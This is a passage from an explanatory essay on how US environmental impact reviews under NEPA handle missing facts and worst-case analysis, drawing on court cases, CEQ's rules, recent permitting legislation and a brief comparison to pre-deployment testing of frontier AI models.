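# Missing Information and Worst-Case Analysis in Impact Reviews, from Environmental Law to Frontier AI Testing

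## What is an impact review, and why are its facts often missing?

An impact review is a study of the possible effects of a proposed action that the people responsible must finish before they act. The best-known legal model is the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970. It requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before they build, fund or permit something. Much of the legal thinking about missing facts developed around this law.

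The Congressional Research Service's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* traces impact reviews to a complaint in the 1960s that federal agencies pursued their own missions and were neither able nor inclined to consider the environment. At a Senate hearing in April 1969, the witness Lynton Caldwell urged Congress to give any new policy an "action-forcing, operational aspect", and Senator Henry Jackson agreed that a declaration alone would change little. Jackson's amended bill required officials to make a "finding" that they had studied the environmental impact. House and Senate negotiators changed the finding to a "detailed statement", later called the environmental impact statement (EIS). A finding can be one line, but a detailed statement has to show what the agency knows, so a careful reader can also see what information is missing.

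### Which actions need a review, and how much

The duty covers "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". Eos' *Plan to End NEPA’s Regulatory Reign of Terror Is Finalized* gives the examples of buying parkland, establishing a military complex and constructing a highway. A private project can also come under the Act if it needs a federal permit.

Not every federal decision requires an impact review. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* does not require an agency to prepare an environmental document if the action is not final, if the agency has no power to take environmental factors into account, or if preparing the document would clearly and fundamentally conflict with another law. An agency can also rely on a categorical exclusion, which the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ)'s *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act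 Implementing Regulations* (2026) describes as an agency's determination that a category of actions normally has no significant environmental effect. CEQ is the White House body whose NEPA regulations applied across the government from 1979 until their removal in 2025.

For everything else there are two levels of study. An agency must write an EIS when it can reasonably foresee a significant effect. It writes a shorter document, an environmental assessment (EA), when it foresees no significant effect or when the significance is "unknown". The EA ends in either a finding of no significant impact or a decision that an EIS is necessary. Amendments of June 2023 limit an EA to 75 pages and one year, and an EIS to 150 pages (300 for an action of extraordinary complexity) and two years. The agency can extend either deadline.

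An agency that does not know how serious a project's effects will be starts with the smaller study, the EA, which is a sensible way to screen projects. But when CEQ rewrote its rule on missing information in 1986, it applied the rule only to EISs, reasoning that the analysis was too detailed for an EA. A project could therefore fall outside the rule because nobody had established that its effects were significant.

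### A ski resort as an example

In 1978 Methow Recreation applied to the US Forest Service for a permit to run a downhill ski resort on Sandy Butte, a 6,000-foot mountain in a national forest in Washington State. Issuing the permit counted as a major federal action, so the Forest Service had to prepare an EIS first. The resulting dispute reached the Supreme Court as *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, describes the review in unusual detail.

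The Forest Service compared five alternatives, from "no action" up to a resort with 16 lifts and 10,500 skiers at a time. For each, it considered effects on water, soil, wildlife, air, vegetation, scenery, land use and transport, and likely changes in the valley's population. An EIS needs such a comparison because you can't tell what a project adds without knowing what would happen anyway. Even under "no action," the Service expected cars, fireplaces and wood stoves on private land to push the valley's air below state standards unless local government acted. Each larger version of the resort would have made the air worse.

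The Forest Service circulated a draft in 1982, and the Washington Department of Game objected that the state's largest migratory deer herd was in danger. The department estimated that more than 30,000 mule deer lived in the affected area and warned that the herd could shrink by over half. Hunters had taken 3,247 deer there in 1981, and the department estimated that each one brought the state about $1,980 in spending, so it predicted losses of more than $3 million a year. The Forest Service estimated a possible 15 percent decline. It kept that estimate in the final EIS but summarised the state's view, and it warned that effects outside the resort were hard to predict because nobody knew where private owners would build.

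The public record is meant to show disagreements like this one. The agency that wanted to issue the permit gave one figure, a wildlife agency gave another more than three times as large, and anyone reading the EIS could see both. The current statute still requires agencies to ask the public for comments and relevant information and studies when they announce an EIS. The CEQ regulations in force at the time of the ski case went further by requiring agencies to seek comments on the draft and to discuss responsible opposing views in the final version.

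In July 1984 the regional forester approved the second-largest option, with 16 lifts and room for 8,200 skiers. Four organisations appealed to the chief of the Forest Service, lost, and went to court. A magistrate found the EIS adequate. The court of appeals disagreed, partly because the Forest Service had not worked out a detailed plan for reducing the harm. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision.

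### Procedure and outcome

Justice Stevens, writing for the Court, held that NEPA prohibits "uninformed - rather than unwise - agency action". NEPA would have allowed the Forest Service to approve the resort even if that meant losing 15 percent, 50 percent or all of the deer, he wrote, provided it had identified and evaluated the loss beforehand. Another statute might still have prohibited the approval.

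Stevens thought the procedure almost certain to affect what agencies decide, since it makes them look at consequences before they have committed money and land. It also alerts others who can act. For instance, Okanogan County, not the Forest Service, controlled the zoning on which much of the deer's winter range depended.

A law that requires only an informed decision still depends heavily on what counts as informed. If an agency could meet its duty by admitting that it did not know, the easiest way through the review would be to stay ignorant, but if it had to know everything, it could never approve anything. Every rule about missing information is an attempt to set a standard between these extremes.

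Courts have settled most disputes over NEPA's review requirements, because no agency can enforce them and people who think a review is inadequate have to sue. Critics quoted by the Congressional Research Service call these lawsuits a means of delaying projects, while others answer that lawsuits arise only where agencies fail to follow the procedure. *Repealing Environmental Law’s Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, reports that the Supreme Court has decided eighteen NEPA cases and that the environmental plaintiffs lost all of them.

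The latest of them, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), also weakened review in the lower courts. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that judges should defer to an agency on which environmental effects to consider, so long as its choices "fall within a broad zone of reasonableness". Richard Lazarus, a Harvard law professor, called the decision "a major cutback" and read it as barring consideration of a project's upstream and downstream effects (Michigan Public, 2025).

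The rules under the statute have also changed. President Trump revoked the 1977 order on which the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) had based its regulations, and CEQ concluded that it could not bind other agencies without the order. Agencies now follow their own procedures, and several have replaced much or all of their regulations with non-binding guidance, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*. Congress may go further. After negotiators announced a deal in September 2026, the Senate voted 62 to 33 for a permitting bill and sent it to the House, as reported in CBS News' *Senate passes bipartisan permitting reform bill designed to boost energy projects*. The bill would limit legal challenges under NEPA and other environmental laws, according to Hindustan Times' *US Senate passes bill to speed up, energy infrastructure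 projects*.

Agencies still have a statutory duty to study impacts. But judges now defer to them more and fewer binding rules apply, so an agency's own view of what it needs to find out carries more weight than it did when the Forest Service wrote about the deer.

### Three kinds of missing fact

Facts can be missing for quite different reasons, and the ski resort helps to separate them.

Some facts are missing only because nobody has measured them yet. For example, the Forest Service had yet to evaluate how the resort would affect the routes mule deer take between their summer and winter ranges. Biologists could map those routes with ordinary fieldwork and compare them with the planned runs and roads. The Service proposed to evaluate the effect when it reviewed the developer's master plan, after issuing the permit but before construction.

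Other facts can be measured, but only at great cost or after a long delay. Suppose the Service had wanted to know how much a herd declines in the ten years after a resort town grows up on its winter range. Researchers could follow a similar herd beside a similar new resort, but the study would take ten years, and the permit would have to wait for it.

Other facts cannot be learned by any known method. Where the valley's landowners would build over the following decades depended on sales, loans and county votes that had not yet happened. The Service could forecast this, perhaps well, but no fieldwork in 1984 could have established it.

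CEQ's regulations called these gaps "unavailable" or "incomplete" information. In the preamble to its 1986 rule (Federal Register, 1986), CEQ defined information as unavailable if an agency cannot obtain it because the means to do so are not known, including when the necessary scientific knowledge, expertise, techniques or equipment do not exist. It defined information as incomplete if an agency cannot obtain it because the overall costs, including delay and staff time, are exorbitant.

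The rule itself does not fit the second definition. Its paragraph (a) requires agencies to include "incomplete information" in the EIS if that information is essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives and the costs of obtaining it are not exorbitant. Under the preamble's definition, agencies would have to obtain facts that are both too expensive and affordable, which is impossible. The mismatch looks like a drafting accident. CEQ explained that it had replaced older phrases with the words from the regulation's title for consistency, and that it meant to keep the existing duty.

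Paragraph (a) makes sense only if "incomplete information" is read more broadly, to mean missing facts that known methods could supply, whatever the cost. The map of deer routes and the ten-year herd study are then both incomplete information, and the future pattern of building is unavailable information. A separate legal test determines whether an agency must pay to obtain the missing facts.

These labels can be hard to apply in a dispute. In the ski case, the magistrate thought the Forest Service already had the information it needed about the deer, while the court of appeals thought it might not. An agency also has some reason to label a fact unavailable, since nobody can order it to obtain a fact that no method can supply. The right label can also change over time, because a new instrument may make an unavailable fact merely expensive to obtain.

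### Four responses to a gap

A decision-maker that knows information is missing can disclose the gap, fill it, analyse the worst case, refuse to proceed, or combine these responses.

The least demanding response to missing information is to disclose the gap. Both the 1978 and 1986 versions of CEQ's rule required agencies always to make clear that relevant information was lacking. The Forest Service did roughly this when it warned that private building made the effects on the valley hard to estimate. Readers can use the warning to judge how much to trust a figure such as 15 percent, but it doesn't help anyone find the right figure.

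Filling the gap means paying for the study or waiting for the result. It is the only response that supplies the missing facts, but it works only for incomplete information.

A worst-case analysis accepts that a fact is missing and describes the most severe plausible outcome, as CEQ required from 1979 to 1986. For the deer, the discussion might have centered on the loss of half the herd or more, with the 15 percent estimate as the milder possibility. This shows the reader what is at stake, but it can also "breed endless hypothesis and speculation", which is why CEQ dropped the requirement.

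NEPA lets the official in charge decide whether to proceed when information is missing. In the 1986 preamble, CEQ accepted, quoting an earlier court decision, that "the cost of uncertainty" is among the costs a decision-maker must weigh. The official may go ahead because the benefits outweigh that cost, delay the project until there is more information, or cancel it. An opponent of the ski resort could go to court to demand a better study of the deer, but NEPA alone did not entitle the opponent to a refusal from the Forest Service because the deer's future was uncertain.

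### Why new technologies leave more gaps

By the time of the Supreme Court's decision, the Forest Service had permits in force for about 170 ski areas on federal land, yet it still could not estimate within a factor of three how many deer would be lost to one more. The builders of a new technology have no such record. There may be no earlier installation to observe, and scientists may not yet agree on what to measure or how. A rare accident is unlikely to show up in a short trial. Other people will also use the technology in ways its makers did not plan, and some of the best evidence about those uses comes only after release, too late to inform the decision. With a new technology, a larger share of the missing facts is therefore unavailable rather than simply unmeasured.

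This problem is now acute in artificial intelligence. A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Pre-deployment testing is the testing of its dangerous capabilities, behaviour and safeguards by the developer or outside testers before release. In an afternoon, testers can find out whether a model answers a given set of dangerous questions. It is harder to predict what millions of people will manage to do with the model over the following year, just as it was hard to predict where the valley's landowners would build.

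## When must an agency obtain missing information?

From 1979 until 2025, CEQ's regulations required an agency writing an EIS to obtain missing information and include it in the EIS when three conditions held. The information had to be relevant to significant adverse impacts and essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives, and the overall costs of obtaining it could not be exorbitant. Lawyers know this provision as 40 CFR 1502.22(a), and CEQ kept its substance when it rewrote the rest of the rule in 1986.

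Suppose a company asks a federal agency for a permit to release an engineered bacterium on 500 hectares of farmland to supply maize with nitrogen. Nobody knows how long the microbe will survive in the soil after the harvest or how far it might spread. Researchers could measure its survival by growing it in enclosed plots of the same soil through a winter and a spring, which would cost $2 million and take nine months. The survival data are incomplete information because a known method would supply them.

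### The three conditions

The rule applied only to EISs, so the agency first had to conclude that the release might have significant effects. Under CEQ's regulations at the time, uncertainty counted towards that conclusion. In its 1986 Federal Register preamble, CEQ listed the factors that make an impact significant, including whether the possible effects are "highly uncertain or involve unique or unknown risks". Not knowing what the microbe would do was therefore a reason to prepare an EIS.

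Relevance was the easiest condition to meet. How long a microbe survives in soil, for example, is relevant because one that persists for years might displace the bacteria already living there, while one that dies within weeks is unlikely to. In 1986 CEQ limited the rule to "reasonably foreseeable" impacts, but it defined the phrase to include unlikely catastrophes if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis. An agency therefore couldn't dismiss a fact as irrelevant just because the harm was improbable.

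"Essential" is a stricter word. CEQ did not define it, but it can sensibly be read to cover any fact that could lead a reasonable official to choose a different option. Suppose the agency is comparing a refusal, a full release and a two-hectare trial. If the microbe dies quickly, the full release looks acceptable, but if it lasts for years, the trial or the refusal looks better. The survival data are therefore essential. The microbe's exact growth rate in July is not essential if knowing it wouldn't change the decision. Whether a fact is essential also depends on which alternatives the agency has listed, because with fewer options there are fewer choices the fact could affect.

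Cost was the most disputed issue. CEQ explained in 1986 that "overall costs" meant money, delay and staff time. It declined commenters' request to include comparisons between the price of a study and the size of the risk. CEQ did not intend agencies to weigh the cost of information against the severity of the impact, or to carry out a cost-benefit analysis. Agencies were to judge the cost "in light of overall program needs".

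So whether $2 million is exorbitant depends on the size of the agency's programme, not on the damage the microbe might do. The study would take 5 percent of a $40 million annual budget for biotechnology permits, which the agency would struggle to call exorbitant. If the budget were $3 million, the study would take two-thirds of it, and the agency would have a decent argument.

This would oddly require a well-funded programme to pay for a study of a fairly modest effect, while letting a poor one skip a study of a possible disaster. But CEQ's approach is more practical, because an agency can look up its budget, whereas it can't easily weigh the cost of a study against the severity of a harm when it doesn't know how severe the harm would be.

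CEQ had nearly adopted a weaker test. Its 1985 proposal asked an agency to make only "reasonable efforts" to obtain information that was important "in its judgment". One objection was that the "exorbitant" cost standard was deliberately high, meant to counter agencies' "demonstrated reluctance to seek out information". CEQ restored the old standard and deleted "in its judgment", but said the deletion did not change agencies' existing discretion over how far to investigate. An agency still made the first judgement about what a study would cost and whether science could supply the answer, and an opponent had to persuade a court that the judgement was wrong.

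### How courts enforced the duty

Courts dealt with missing information before CEQ's regulations took effect. In *Alaska v. Andrus* (1978), the state of Alaska challenged a federal sale of offshore oil leases in the Gulf of Alaska, arguing that the Interior Department should have waited for more environmental data. CEQ took its point about the "cost of uncertainty" from this decision. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. let officials go ahead without better data if they judged that doing so was worth that cost. The decision gave agencies a reason to do research but did not establish when they had to do it.

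CEQ cited *Alaska v. Andrus* in 1986 when it moved this weighing to the end of the process, after the EIS and the public comments. Officials could therefore consider the severity of a harm in the final decision, even though CEQ had kept it out of the cost test. An official alarmed about the microbe could delay the permit until the survival study was done, but a worried neighbour could not use the same alarm to show that the study was affordable.

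The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, went further in *Save Our Ecosystems v. Clark* (1984). The case was about herbicide spraying by the Forest Service and the Bureau of Land Management in Oregon. The Forest Service had relied on the Environmental Protection Agency's registration of the herbicides. The court held that registration was not enough and that the Forest Service had to research the health effects itself if adequate data did not exist. It read CEQ's rule as calling for original research where necessary. It also judged whether a cost was exorbitant relative to the size of the project or the possible harm.

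That way of measuring cost is hard to reconcile with CEQ's explanation two years later. When commenters asked CEQ to declare that it was overruling the Ninth Circuit's decisions on worst-case analysis, CEQ answered that those opinions rested on the old text and did not apply to the new one. But CEQ had kept the duty in paragraph (a), so the holding that an agency may have to do original research still had a basis in the regulation after 1986, even if the court's comparison of cost with possible harm no longer did.

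In later disputes, whether missing information was "essential" mattered more than the cost of obtaining it. *Native Village of Point Hope v. Salazar* (2010) concerned another sale of oil leases, in the Chukchi Sea off north-west Alaska. The agency acknowledged in the EIS that it lacked a great deal of information about the area's wildlife. A federal district judge sent the EIS back because the agency had not determined whether the missing information was relevant or essential, or whether it could obtain it at an acceptable cost. The agency then reviewed the gaps and concluded that it needed none of the missing information at the leasing stage, since further reviews would come before anyone drilled. In 2014 the Ninth Circuit accepted this conclusion but faulted the EIS's estimate of how much oil the leases would yield.

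An agency therefore had to answer the regulation's questions in writing, but it could answer "not yet". That is reasonable when a project really does proceed in stages, as with oil leasing, where signing the lease doesn't itself cause a spill. It would be a poor answer for the microbe. Once the company has spread the bacterium over 500 hectares, the agency can't remove it from the soil after a later review, so the two-hectare trial is the only option that leaves something to decide later.

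An agency could also avoid a worst-case analysis by obtaining the missing information. CEQ's preamble cites *Friends of Endangered Species v. Jantzen* (1985), in which the Ninth Circuit required no worst-case analysis because the agency already had the information it needed. The worst-case rule, while in force, therefore gave agencies a self-interested reason to pay for studies.

### From "exorbitant" to "unreasonable"

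CEQ lowered the standard in July 2020, when it revised nearly all of its regulations. It renumbered the rule on missing information as 1502.21 and replaced "exorbitant" with "unreasonable", so agencies had to obtain essential information only if the overall costs were not unreasonable. Elsewhere in the regulations, CEQ told agencies to use reliable existing data and said they did not have to undertake new scientific and technical research. These provisions are in tension, because if no one has recorded an essential fact, an agency can obtain it only through new research. CEQ's next major revision, in May 2024, undid much of the 2020 rule but kept "unreasonable".

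A cost can be unreasonable without being exorbitant. An agency with a $40 million programme might well persuade a judge that $2 million and nine months is too much to spend on one permit. But the new word could also help the agency's opponents. Whether a cost is reasonable depends partly on what is at stake, so the new word seems to bring back the comparison between cost and the severity of the possible harm, which CEQ ruled out in 1986. Someone who feared an irreversible change in the soil could argue that $2 million is a reasonable price for finding out whether it would happen.

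### The clause Congress added in 2023

Congress added its own research test to NEPA in June 2023, in the same amendments that set the page limits and deadlines. Under 42 U.S.C. 4336(b)(3), an agency may use "any reliable data source". It need not do new scientific or technical research unless that research is "essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives" and neither the cost nor the time required is unreasonable.

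Much of this wording comes from CEQ's rule, in which CEQ told agencies that they "shall include" essential information if they could afford it. Congress instead told agencies that they don't have to do research, and then made an exception. When the exception applies, an agency can't rely on that general permission, but the statute doesn't expressly require it to do the research. A court that wanted to order the survival study would probably have to find the duty elsewhere in NEPA, for instance in the requirements that agencies use reliable data and protect the scientific integrity of their documents.

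Congress also made time a separate test. CEQ had counted delay as one of the overall costs, so an agency could weigh a slow study's low price against its length. Under the 2023 clause, an agency can decline a cheap study solely because it would take unreasonably long. The statutory deadlines make this more likely, since a nine-month study would take up most of the year that an agency has for an EA.

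The excuse is also narrower than it looks, because it covers only "new scientific or technical research", while CEQ's duty covered information of every kind. If the company already has unpublished survival data from its own greenhouse, asking for the data isn't research, so the clause doesn't excuse the agency from asking.

The clause's opening words, "in making a determination under this subsection", cause the most trouble because the subsection is about choosing between an EA and an EIS. Read literally, the clause limits the research an agency must do to make that choice but leaves open how much research the EIS then requires.

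Other wording in the 2023 amendments supports the literal reading. In the next section, Congress told the lead agency to consider other agencies' analyses "in preparing an environmental document", a phrase that covers the contents of a review. Congress did not use that phrase in the research clause. But a "reasoned choice among alternatives" is an odd standard for deciding between an EA and an EIS, because at that stage the agency is asking whether the effects are significant and may not have compared any alternatives yet. CEQ had used the phrase for the EIS since 1978, so an agency can argue that Congress meant the clause to cover the whole review. The text better supports the literal reading, but that reading doesn't necessarily help someone who wants more research. CEQ's rule governed the EIS while it existed. Without that rule, the literal reading leaves no express test for the EIS.

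### What remained after CEQ's rules went

In *Marin Audubon Society v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2024), environmental groups objected to a plan for tourist flights over national parks near San Francisco. Neither side had brought the case to challenge CEQ's authority. But the appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that NEPA gave CEQ no power to issue binding regulations and that an executive order could not grant that power, as Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026) explains. When the full court declined to rehear the case in January 2025, a majority of its judges said the ruling on CEQ's authority was unnecessary to the result.

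By then the question was becoming less important, because President Trump had already revoked the order behind the regulations and, on 25 February 2025, the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) published an interim rule removing them all. In that rule CEQ concluded only that it "may lack authority" to bind other agencies. It received about 108,000 submissions in response, of which roughly 90,000 were form letters and 457 were unique public comments. The final rule of 8 January 2026 adopted the interim one without changes, but CEQ now stated flatly that it lacked the authority.

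The duty to obtain missing information disappeared with the rest, leaving the matter to each agency's own procedures, which take different forms. The Interior Department put its June 2025 procedures in a handbook. The Agriculture Department, which includes the Forest Service, published an interim rule. The Defense Department issued procedures for the whole department, while the Air Force and the Navy withdrew their separate regulations. A department can still promise more research than Congress requires, but a promise in a handbook is easier to withdraw than one in a regulation, and harder for outsiders to enforce.

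The Supreme Court's decision in *Seven County* (2025) weakened enforcement further. The case concerned a railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin, and the Court let the agency leave out the effects of the oil drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. An agency doesn't need to obtain information about effects that it may leave out. The Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)* notes that the Court acknowledged a "gray area" here and told judges to defer to agencies about indirect effects in another place or at a later time. The microbe's spread to a neighbouring farm three years after the release might be such an effect.

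Deference also covers the research test, since whether a study is essential and whether nine months is too long are the sort of practical judgements that the Court wanted left to agencies. Justice Kavanaugh added that a shortcoming in an EIS does not necessarily require a court to set aside the approval, at least if there is no reason to think that a fuller EIS might have led the agency to refuse it. Someone who sues over a missing study would then have to show that its results could have changed the decision, which is hard to do without the results.

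### Two bills and a new cut-off date

The House tried to limit the duty more directly. It passed the SPEED Act on 18 December 2025 by 221 votes to 196, with 11 Democrats in favour, according to the Washington Examiner's *House passes bill to cut red tape blocking energy and infrastructure projects* (2025). The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *SPEED Act* (2025) keeps the 2023 test, but an agency would never have to undertake new research after it received an application, even if the research was essential, quick and cheap. Agencies often first hear of a private project through the application, so very little research could be compulsory.

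The bill would also have freed agencies from having to consider other people's research if it became public after the agency received the application or announced the review, whichever came first. An agency could not have delayed its review document or its decision while waiting for new research or information that was not available by that date. It could still have started the survival study, but it could not have held back the permit until the results came in. As a safeguard, the House preserved whatever duty agencies have under general administrative law to review information in public comments.

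A year later, Congress instead enacted the Senate's permitting bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). Senate negotiators released it on 30 September 2026, and the Senate passed an amended version on 19 November. The House approved the bill on 1 December, by 249 votes to 176 according to Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026). President Trump signed it two days later, according to The White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026).

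BAAJA also has a cut-off date for research, but a later one. *The Managers' Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (Bookbinder, 2026) quotes the clause, under which an agency need not consider scientific or technical research that comes out after it has announced that it will prepare an environmental document. Under the SPEED Act, the cut-off could have been the date of the application, which may be months earlier. The BAAJA clause does not by itself forbid an agency to carry out a study or read someone else's.

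David Bookbinder, an environmental lawyer who opposes the Act, objects that agencies can now ignore a study even if someone submits it before the comment deadline. He sees no reason for the clause except to limit the unfavourable information an agency must consider. He wrote his memo before the final vote, but it was about the amended bill, and the clause seems to have stayed the same. The *Summary of Changes Contained in Substitute Amendment*, prepared by Democrats on the Senate ENR and EPW committees, lists no change to the research clause among the amendment's changes to the NEPA title.

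I think it is too strong to say that the clause has no other rationale.

Another reason for a cut-off is that new papers appear all the time, and an opponent could otherwise use each one to demand a fresh analysis. Supporters of the Act care a great deal about delay. In CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* (2026), Energy Secretary Chris Wright claims that over a trillion dollars' worth of approved projects are "just sitting there because permitting is holding them up". But an EIS can take two years, so a cut-off at the start is very early. A cut-off shortly before the final decision would also have stopped opponents from endlessly reopening the analysis.

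BAAJA also makes it harder for outsiders to spot missing information in time. CEQ's regulations required agencies to seek comments on a draft EIS, which let the Washington Department of Game dispute the Forest Service's deer estimate. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out that BAAJA does not require comments on a draft. The public can comment on the notice of intent for up to 75 days, but by then the agency has not written the analysis that would reveal what it doesn't know.

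The Act may also reduce the number of facts that count as essential. It requires the alternatives in a review to align with the project sponsor's goals, according to Foley & Lardner's *Congress Passes BAAJA* (2026). If the company's goal is to treat 500 hectares next spring, the agency might drop the two-hectare trial from its list. The survival data would still matter to the choice between approval and refusal, but the agency would no longer consider the option that made the best use of them.

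### The microbe under current law

Under the 1986 rule, an agency with a $40 million programme would almost certainly have had to obtain the survival data once it began an EIS. Today the same agency would start with an EA, which has a one-year deadline, because NEPA now requires an EA when an action's significance is unknown, and nobody knows whether the microbe's effects would be significant.

Unless BAAJA also changed the 2023 clause, the agency can then decline the study if its cost or time frame is unreasonable. A nine-month study would leave the agency three months of the year to hire the researchers, interpret the results and write the EA. It could ask for longer, but extensions now require the sponsor's approval, as the National Law Review's *Top Ten Things to Know About BAAJA* explains. The sponsor might agree if it expected a reassuring result, but probably wouldn't if it wanted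 to plant in the spring.

If the agency decided to write an EIS, the study would fit comfortably into the two years, and the agency would find it harder to call nine months unreasonable. But read literally, the opening words of the 2023 clause keep it from applying to an EIS, and CEQ's rule no longer exists. Opponents would have to rely on NEPA's general requirements and the agency's own procedures, and the judge would owe the agency substantial deference.

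The agency's best chance to get the data may come before the review deadline starts to run. The version of BAAJA that senators introduced in September gave an agency 60 days to decide whether an application was complete or to identify missing information, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Permitting Bill Would Reshape Environmental Permitting And Reviews* (2026). An agency could use such a check to ask the company for survival data, so that the company bore the cost and the delay. It is less clear that the agency could call an application incomplete because the company had not yet run a nine-month experiment.

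Suppose instead that the agency publishes its notice in January without the data, and a university publishes its own survival study in March. Under BAAJA, the agency may read the study but doesn't have to consider it. If the company had applied the previous October, the SPEED Act would have set the cut-off in October, and the agency could have ignored a study from November as well. The SPEED Act would also have barred agencies from considering effects "separate in time or place" from the project. That might have excluded the microbe's later spread, in which case the agency wouldn't have needed to know how long the microbe survives.

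A neighbouring farmer who thought the agency should have done the study would have 150 days after the authorisation to sue. If the farmer won, the court would usually order the agency to correct the review within 180 days but leave the permit in force, so the company could keep spreading the microbe in the meantime. The survival study takes about 270 days, so the court could find that the agency needed the study and still be unable to give it enough time to do it.

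Evidence that the microbe was spreading might also emerge years later. The National Law Review's *Diving into BAAJA* describes strict limits on revoking a permit once a project has all its federal approvals. One of the six exceptions allows action under any applicable law or regulation, so another statute might let the agency step in. The exception for new information is much narrower. If the limits cover a field release, an agency relying on this exception would have to prove that it was preventing harm that was immediate, specific, urgent, substantial and proximate. A bacterium that spreads a few metres through the soil each season could do a lot of damage before the harm met that standard.

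## What did the worst-case rule of 1978 require?

Paragraph (b) of CEQ's 1978 rule, 40 CFR 1502.22, covered cases where an agency could not obtain a missing fact or CEQ did not expect it to. If the agency wanted to go ahead anyway, it had to include a worst-case analysis in its EIS.

CEQ never explained why it had chosen the worst case in particular. When it proposed a replacement in the Federal Register (1985), it could find no reason in the official record, and it noted that neither the courts nor its own earlier guidelines had required such an analysis. It supposed that the drafters had wanted to stop agencies from giving uncertain harms no weight. An agency could easily do this by estimating the income from a new port in dollars but entering nothing for an oil spill because nobody can predict one. The spill would then count as zero in the total.

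### The text of paragraph (b)

The paragraph covered two situations in which information about adverse impacts was unknown. In the first, the information was "essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives" but the overall costs of obtaining it were exorbitant. In the second, the information was "important to the decision" but nobody knew how to obtain it, for example because the means were "beyond the state of the art".

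In the engineered microbe example, if the agency's budget were so small that the $2 million survival study was exorbitant, the agency could skip the study but would have to include a worst-case analysis. If the missing fact were how the microbe might evolve over fifty years in farm soil, no study could supply it at any price, and the agency would have to include the analysis as long as the fact was important.

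"Important" is a lower standard than "essential", so CEQ demanded more of agencies when information was unavailable than when it was too expensive. This makes some sense, because it is hard to prove that a fact would change a decision when nobody can say what the fact might be.

Once either condition held, the agency had to weigh the need for the action against the "risk and severity" of the harm that might follow if it proceeded without the information. If it proceeded, it had to include the worst-case analysis and "an indication of the probability or improbability of its occurrence". CEQ added the reference to improbability after several commenters on the draft complained that the rule would overemphasise remote disasters. The indication did not have to be a number, so an agency with poor data could give a range or explain in words why it thought an accident unlikely.

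Read literally, the rule required the agency to weigh the risk first and describe the disaster only after deciding to proceed, too late for the description to affect the decision. The first appeals court to interpret the rule read it more sensibly and expected officials to use the finished analysis when they decided.

### Question 20

Few agencies complied at first. In 1980 CEQ reviewed how they were following its new regulations and found that EISs "rarely even address this requirement". It thought worst-case analyses were especially necessary for new energy projects, where much of the information did not exist.

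In 1981 CEQ explained the worst-case rule in its answer to Question 20 of the guidance *Forty Most Asked Questions*. The Fifth Circuit later quoted the answer at length in *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983). CEQ said the analysis was meant to tell the public what might happen and to make agencies consider it before acting on uncertain science.

CEQ's example was a facility whose cooling-water intake also draws in young fish. If nobody knew how many fish the intake would kill, the agency had to disclose and consider the possible loss of the entire commercial or sport fishery. CEQ also wanted agencies to cover "a spectrum of events of higher probability but less drastic impact". For the cooling-water intake, that might mean describing a slight decline in the catch, a few bad seasons, and the closure of the fishery, with a rough likelihood for each. A reader who sees only the closure can't tell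 whether it is one of many bad outcomes or a rare extreme.

### A supertanker in Galveston Bay

Galveston Bay is the largest estuary in Texas, and 98 percent of the state's commercial fishing industry depended on fish that spend part of their lives there. Oil tankers averaging 50,000 deadweight tons (a measure of carrying capacity) made more than 2,000 trips a year through its congested channels. In 1978 the city's port utility and a private company asked the Army Corps of Engineers for permits to deepen the channels and build a terminal for supertankers of up to 320,000 tons. Colonel James Sigler, the Corps' district engineer, issued the permits in July 1980, and the Sierra Club and four other groups sued the following year.

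In the EIS, the Corps estimated how often oil spills would occur, modelled how an average spill would spread during the first 24 hours, and described the likely damage to habitats. It concluded that "any substantial spill" might do severe local damage but would have only a minor impact on the bay. The trial court saw that a one-day model of an average spill could not support a conclusion about every spill, but it upheld the EIS because it thought an analysis of a total cargo loss would be "guesswork".

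The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, reversed that ruling in January 1983. The Corps argued that CEQ's older, advisory guidelines should govern the case because it had begun the EIS before the new regulations took effect. But the Corps had said in the EIS that it was following the new regulations, and the judges held it to that choice.

The appeals court then asked whether paragraph (b) applied. The trial court had found that the missing information was not essential. The appeals court did not need to review that finding, because everyone agreed that predicting the effects of a total cargo loss after the first 24 hours was beyond the state of the art. The information therefore only had to be important, and it was, because oil spills were the main subject of the controversy.

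The Corps also argued that the accident was too remote to analyse. The judges answered that CEQ had not allowed agencies to omit the analysis because an accident was remote. An agency was supposed to state the probability so that the official could take it into account. As for guesswork, the trial court had asked the Sierra Club to show how to perform an accurate analysis. But the rule applied only where accurate methods were missing or too expensive, so this demand would have made it meaningless. The Sierra Club had presented evidence that analysts could project the oil's movement past the first day from existing knowledge of tides and currents. The judges required some such "base of information", but said that courts should not examine the projections as rigorously as the rest of an EIS.

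The court allowed the Corps to reissue the permits after rewriting the EIS and reconsidering its decision. Meisner (1986), in *Analysis of a Worst Case Oil Spill Requirement for a Galveston, Texas*, argues that including the worst-case analysis from the start would have been better economically as well as environmentally. The Corps saved little time by leaving it out, since it had to return to the EIS two and a half years after issuing the permits.

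### What the tanker analysis should have contained

The rule, Question 20 and the judgment together make it fairly clear what the Corps should have written, although neither CEQ nor the court provided a template.

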